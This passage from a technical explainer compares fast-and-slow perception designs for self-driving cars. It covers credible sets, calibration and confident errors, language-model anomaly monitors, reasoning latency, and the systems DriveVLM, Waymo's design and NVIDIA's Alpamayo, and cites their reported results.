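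The paper suggests several kinds of logic but doesn't choose one. Bayes' rule could also combine the detectors' answers. If Car is left out, the odds of a cyclist against a pedestrian start at 0.55 to 0.40, or 1.375 to 1. Suppose the detector for feet on the ground answers yes for 90 percent of people walking bicycles and 10 percent of riders. A yes then cuts the odds to 0.15 to 1. Suppose a second detector, for a body beside the frame, answers yes for 80 percent of walkers and 20 percent of riders. If it also answers yes, the odds fall to 0.04 to 1, and the probability of a pedestrian is 96 percent. But if both detectors rely on the same blurred outline, the second answer adds little and the true probability is lower.

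Salay and Czarnecki require the slow reasoner's answer to override the fast classifier's and to be no worse. Developers would have to verify that it is no worse, because reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as when a vision-language model reports what is usually there rather than what the image shows. Normalization is another demanding requirement. A network that could convert any view of an object to a standard description would remove much of the difficulty with unusual poses, but the paper describes this as a problem researchers are still working on.

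### Acting before the class is certain

When there is no time to reason, the fast classifier can pass on a credible set instead of a single class. This is the smallest group of classes whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level. With Cyclist at 0.55 and Pedestrian at 0.40, the 95 percent credible set is {Cyclist, Pedestrian}, because their probabilities add up to exactly 0.95. At 96 percent, the set would also include Car.

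The car then chooses an action that is safe for every class in the set. A cyclist will probably continue along the lane, while a pedestrian may turn and step into the road, so the car could slow down and leave room for either. If the probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often each class is correct, the set contains the true class at least 95 percent of the time, so the chosen action is safe at least that often.

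Choosing an action that is safe for every class in the set often means being more cautious than necessary, and sometimes no such action exists. If the set contains a person and a cloud of steam, and a truck is close behind, braking hard is right if the object is a person but needlessly risks a rear-end collision if it is steam.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software did roughly the opposite, predicting the woman's path from one label at a time. The published timeline lists only those labels, not their probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a credible set would have included Pedestrian.

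### Confident errors

Calibration is usually measured as an average over many images. Suppose a classifier assigns a 0.98 probability of showing a cyclist to each of 10,000 images, of which 9,800 show real cyclists and 200 show cyclists pictured on vehicles. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on these images, and its 95 percent credible set for each image is {Cyclist}. That set is right for 98 percent of the images but wrong for all 200 that show a pictured cyclist. In a car stuck behind one of those vehicles, the classifier would be wrong in frame after frame.

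The average also depends on where the car drives. In a city with ten times as many pictured cyclists and the same number of real ones, the set would contain the right answer only 83 percent of the time (9,800 out of 11,800). If the only classes are Cyclist, Pedestrian and Car, no credible set can contain the right answer for a picture.

The slow reasoner doesn't help in this example. If the program reasons only when the highest probability is below 0.9, it examines none of the 200 pictures. Raising the limit to 0.99 would make it examine all of them, but also all 9,800 real cyclists.

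Salay and Czarnecki partly concede this, writing that their confidence check may need many classes to catch look-alikes such as the BicycleRide example. For atypical members of a class, they expect the probabilities to be spread almost evenly, which would trigger the reasoner. But Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, note that neural networks' uncertainty scores are often poorly calibrated on data unlike their training data. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.97 that a rider on a recumbent is a car, the procedure stops at step 3.

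The 2022 paper also discusses a different trigger, proposed by Jha, Rushby and Shankar in 2020. Their system predicts what it will observe next and starts reasoning when the prediction is badly wrong. This might work for the van when it turns, because the pictured cyclist would unexpectedly slide sideways without pedalling. But the picture may not do anything unexpected while the van drives straight ahead at a steady speed.

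Salay and Czarnecki propose a design but report no experiments with it. They list fast detection of unfamiliar inputs as a key limitation. They also still want to test whether slow reasoning can correct the fast classifier's errors on such inputs accurately enough. Other researchers have since built systems that test parts of this design.

### Stop signs on billboards

Elhafsi and colleagues studied scenes where familiar objects appear in misleading combinations. Teslas had braked for stop signs pictured on billboards and reacted to switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck. The researchers recreated both situations in the driving simulator CARLA, and both made the simulated car stop in places such as the middle of an intersection. In other scenes, they put an unusual object, such as an elephant or a boat, in the next lane.

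Their monitor examined the scene twice a second. An object detector turned the camera image into phrases such as "a stop sign on a billboard", and a language model from the GPT-3 family reasoned step by step about whether anything described could confuse the car. They compared it with two monitors that don't use language. One, SCOD, estimates how much to trust an object detector's output, and the other uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how much an image differs from ordinary ones.

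| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards caught | Traffic lights on trucks caught | Strange objects caught | False alarms in ordinary views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |

The scoring was generous to both SCOD and the language model, because a single alert at any time while the misleading object was in view counted as a success. In the billboard scenes, SCOD's false-alarm rate was 11 percent, close to the language model's 14 percent, but it caught only 2 of the 16 signs, while the language model caught 15. This supports the worry about confident errors, since a pictured stop sign looks like a real one and is unlikely to make a detector uncertain.

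Low confidence still helps detect other errors. SCOD caught 80 percent of an object detector's ordinary mistakes, such as wrong labels or badly placed boxes, while the language model caught 9 percent. Both had false-alarm rates above 40 percent. A car might therefore need both kinds of monitor.

Most of the language model's errors began with the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions from the simulator, the language model flagged all 50 misleading scenes, and false alarms fell from 22 to 8 percent. The language model could infer that a sign on a billboard doesn't apply to traffic, but it relied on the object detector to identify the billboard. When a van has a picture of a cyclist on it, the difficult step is likewise recognizing that the cyclist is a picture.

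Another experiment tested look-alikes with a simulated robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. Sometimes this object resembled a block or a bowl. One was a spatula with a square purple head, which the robot mistook for a purple block. The language model, working from written descriptions, flagged 86 percent of the look-alikes and 16 percent of the other extra objects. A monitor that detected unfamiliar images flagged 51 and 24 percent, respectively. The language model missed a light brown hat beside an orange bowl because the colour names differed, although the colours looked similar. Checking the picture could have corrected this mistake.

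### Keeping options open during the delay

A moving car can't pause while a language model writes out its reasoning, as a simulator can. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed around this delay. The system uses the language model to reason when a scene is unfamiliar, regardless of how confident the classifier is.

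The system stores numerical summaries of scenes in which the robot has worked reliably. A small language model summarizes the current scene in the same way, and the program compares the two. In the simplest version the score is:

unfamiliarity = −(highest similarity to any stored scene)

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 95 percent of the stored scenes fall below it when each is compared with the others. An alarm starts a larger language model, which decides whether the unfamiliar thing is dangerous and which of several prepared escape plans to follow. Until it decides, the robot moves only in ways that keep those plans possible, which generally slows it down.

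The delays differ enormously. In the last column, the distance is how far a car would travel at 20 metres per second, about the speed of the car in Tempe:

| Component | Average time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector and small language model | 0.053 s | 1.1 m |
| GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning, over a network | 3.1 s | 62 m |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, over a network | 18.9 s | 378 m |

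The first radar detection in Tempe came 5.6 seconds before the impact. GPT-3.5 could have answered in that time, leaving about 2.5 seconds to act, while GPT-4 would have answered far too late. Newer models can be much faster, but any delay leaves less distance to stop.

In 500 simulated drone flights, a planner that accounted for the language model's delay always reached the emergency landing area the model chose. A planner that prepared escape plans but ignored the delay succeeded 23 percent of the time, and one that planned only after the danger was known succeeded 15 percent. The simulation assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds, and it tested whether the drone could reach the chosen area, not whether the model chose well.

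The researchers tested GPT-4's judgement separately on written descriptions of unusual situations for an air taxi. Step-by-step reasoning, which takes longer, raised the share of dangerous situations in which GPT-4 called for an intervention from 65 to 89 percent. For harmless situations, the share rose from 6 to 10 percent.

Using two stages can reduce false alarms, but each stage can also miss a danger. If the fast stage flags 95 percent of dangerous scenes and the slow stage recognizes 89 percent of those, the system responds to about 85 percent of dangerous scenes. If the fast stage also flags 5 percent of ordinary scenes and the slow stage wrongly intervenes in a tenth of those, the system intervenes needlessly in 0.5 percent of ordinary scenes. At ten checks a second, that would still mean one needless intervention every 20 seconds if the checks were independent. Successive views are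 much alike, however, so false alarms would probably come in clusters.

In simulated driving scenes, the best fast detector used the simulator's correct lists of objects and caught 95 percent of the misleading scenes, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. A version that used CLIP to work directly from camera images caught 86 percent at the same false-alarm rate. But when its stored scenes came only from other routes, its false-alarm rate rose to 57 percent because it flagged new streets as suspicious.

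The detector that uses object lists avoids this problem but can still miss look-alikes. If the list describes a picture of a cyclist as "a cyclist on the road", the scene counts as familiar and the slow reasoner never starts. Starting the slow reasoner when a scene is unfamiliar, instead of when confidence is low, helps only if the fast stage represents what makes the scene unusual.

### Running both parts all the time

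A car doesn't have to decide when to start reasoning if the slow part runs continuously. *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, DriveVLM-Dual, built by researchers at Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto. A vision-language model describes the scene, picks out the most important objects, and proposes a path. A faster conventional planner runs on a separate processor and can start from the latest proposal. The vision-language model took 410 milliseconds on average on the car's hardware, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels about 8 metres.

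The two parts also exchange information about objects. If a conventional detector and the vision-language model agree on an object's class and its location in the image, the model receives the object's measured position, direction and past movement. If the detector labels someone walking a bicycle a cyclist and the model labels the same person a pedestrian, the program doesn't match the two detections. The model would then have to work without those measurements in a case where a second opinion would be useful.

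Tian and colleagues tested planning on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded urban driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. They compared planned paths with the recorded ones and estimated how often a planned path would cause a collision:

| System | Average distance from the recorded path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD, a fast planner, alone | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| Vision-language model alone | 0.40 m | 0.27% |
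| Both together, with VAD | 0.31 m | 0.10% |
| UniAD, another planner, alone | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| Both together, with UniAD | 0.39 m | 0.20% |

Each combination did better than either of its parts, even though the vision-language model alone had almost twice VAD's collision rate. The model benefited too, as measurements from the conventional detector had already reduced its own collision rate from 0.35 to 0.27 percent.

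These figures concern planned paths in mostly ordinary scenes, so they don't show whether the slow part corrected wrong labels. Tian and colleagues also built a collection of difficult scenes with strangely shaped vehicles, road debris and animals. Another language model scored the vision-language model's descriptions of these scenes at 0.71, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4V. But they compared their model only with other vision-language models, so it's unclear whether it noticed things that the fast system missed. The planning scores seem to come from a model with 9.6 billion weights, while the car had room for fewer than 4 billion. They deployed the smaller version on a production vehicle and published a video of it.

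### What Waymo has disclosed

Waymo's robotaxis use a related design. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a fast component combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, while a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini interprets the camera images. Both feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. A separate program checks the path before the car follows it. In August 2026, Waymo again called this arrangement "thinking fast and slow".

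Waymo illustrates what the slow part contributes with a vehicle on fire. The lane beside it may be clear, so the fast part detects enough room to pass, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should take another route. Both parts may have recognized the vehicle correctly, but the vision-language model adds knowledge of what burning vehicles do.

A separate fast part avoids the delay of slower reasoning. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says that "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car.

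Unlike the 2022 proposal, Waymo describes no confidence check that starts the reasoning and no rule that the slow answer overrides the fast one. The third component receives both outputs and learned during training how to use them. This could help with a cyclist pictured on a van, since the lidar measurements of a flat door would reach the planner even if the vision-language model mistook the picture for a real cyclist. But a learned method is harder to inspect than a written rule, which is presumably one reason for the separate check at the end.

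In slides from 2026, Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, with 82 to 92 percent fewer crashes in three categories than an average human driver would have over the same distance. These company figures cover the whole service, including its sensors and its choice of where to operate. Waymo does not report how much the vision-language model adds, so the figures are evidence that a car with this design can drive safely, but only weak evidence that this slower model is the reason.

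Much of the reasoning also happens before the car drives. Waymo first trains large models that are too slow for use on the road, then trains smaller ones to imitate them. A large model could in principle spend minutes on an image of a flower-covered bicycle, and its answer could then be used to train the small model. This removes the delay, but the small model still has to generalize from its training examples, so it may fail on rare cases.

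### One model that reasons when needed

The rival approach puts perception, reasoning and planning in a single model. An early example is Waymo's own *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which builds on a large multimodal language model and turns camera data directly into a planned path, a set of detected objects and a description of the road layout. Its developers wanted to make full use of the knowledge the language model already had from its earlier training.

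Speed was the main obstacle to using vision-language models for driving. *SOLVE* (2025) states that most driving methods built on these models needed too much computation to make decisions in real time, and *AD-EE* (2025) lists object detection and path planning among the tasks that the delay impairs.

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) describes a model meant to overcome this. Alpamayo 2 Edge has about 2 billion weights in its reasoning part and writes out reasoning only when needed. On a routine stretch of road, it goes directly from the camera images to a path. According to a machine-generated summary on the page, the delay from image to path is 160 to 190 milliseconds on NVIDIA's car computer. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels less than 4 metres in that time. The summary doesn't specify whether the delay includes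 any written reasoning, which would normally take longer.

NVIDIA also reports that further training in a simulator improved the model's driving by 48.9 percent over the best earlier version of the same model. This comparison measures the benefit of the training, not of the reasoning. Measuring the benefit of the reasoning would require running the finished model on the same scenes with reasoning switched on and off.

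NVIDIA reports two kinds of results for Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model that developers can use to train smaller ones. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, the best of six proposed paths was on average 0.91 metres from the path the car actually took over 6.4 seconds. But when the model controlled a simulated car in 913 reconstructed scenes, it had collisions and close encounters that the comparison with recorded paths had not revealed. The nuScenes results for DriveVLM-Dual could miss such problems too, because a recorded scene doesn't change when the car does something different.

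A single model has no separate parts that can disagree about a label, and its reasoning can use everything its vision component computes. But one misreading can affect all its outputs. If the vision component represents the picture on the van as a real cyclist, both the path and the written explanation will probably treat it as one. A separate reasoner with its own sensors or image network could make different mistakes, which gives the car a chance to detect the disagreement. The reasoner in the 2022 design has less of this advantage because it queries the same normalized image that the fast classifier used.

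Confident errors are a problem for adaptive reasoning too. The model has to decide from its initial assessment whether a scene needs more reasoning, and a picture of a cyclist may look like routine traffic. NVIDIA's developers could train the model to reason about such scenes, but they would first have to know which scenes it wrongly treats as routine. The published driving scores don't identify those scenes, because a car that slows down for a picture of a cyclist can still end up close to the recorded path.
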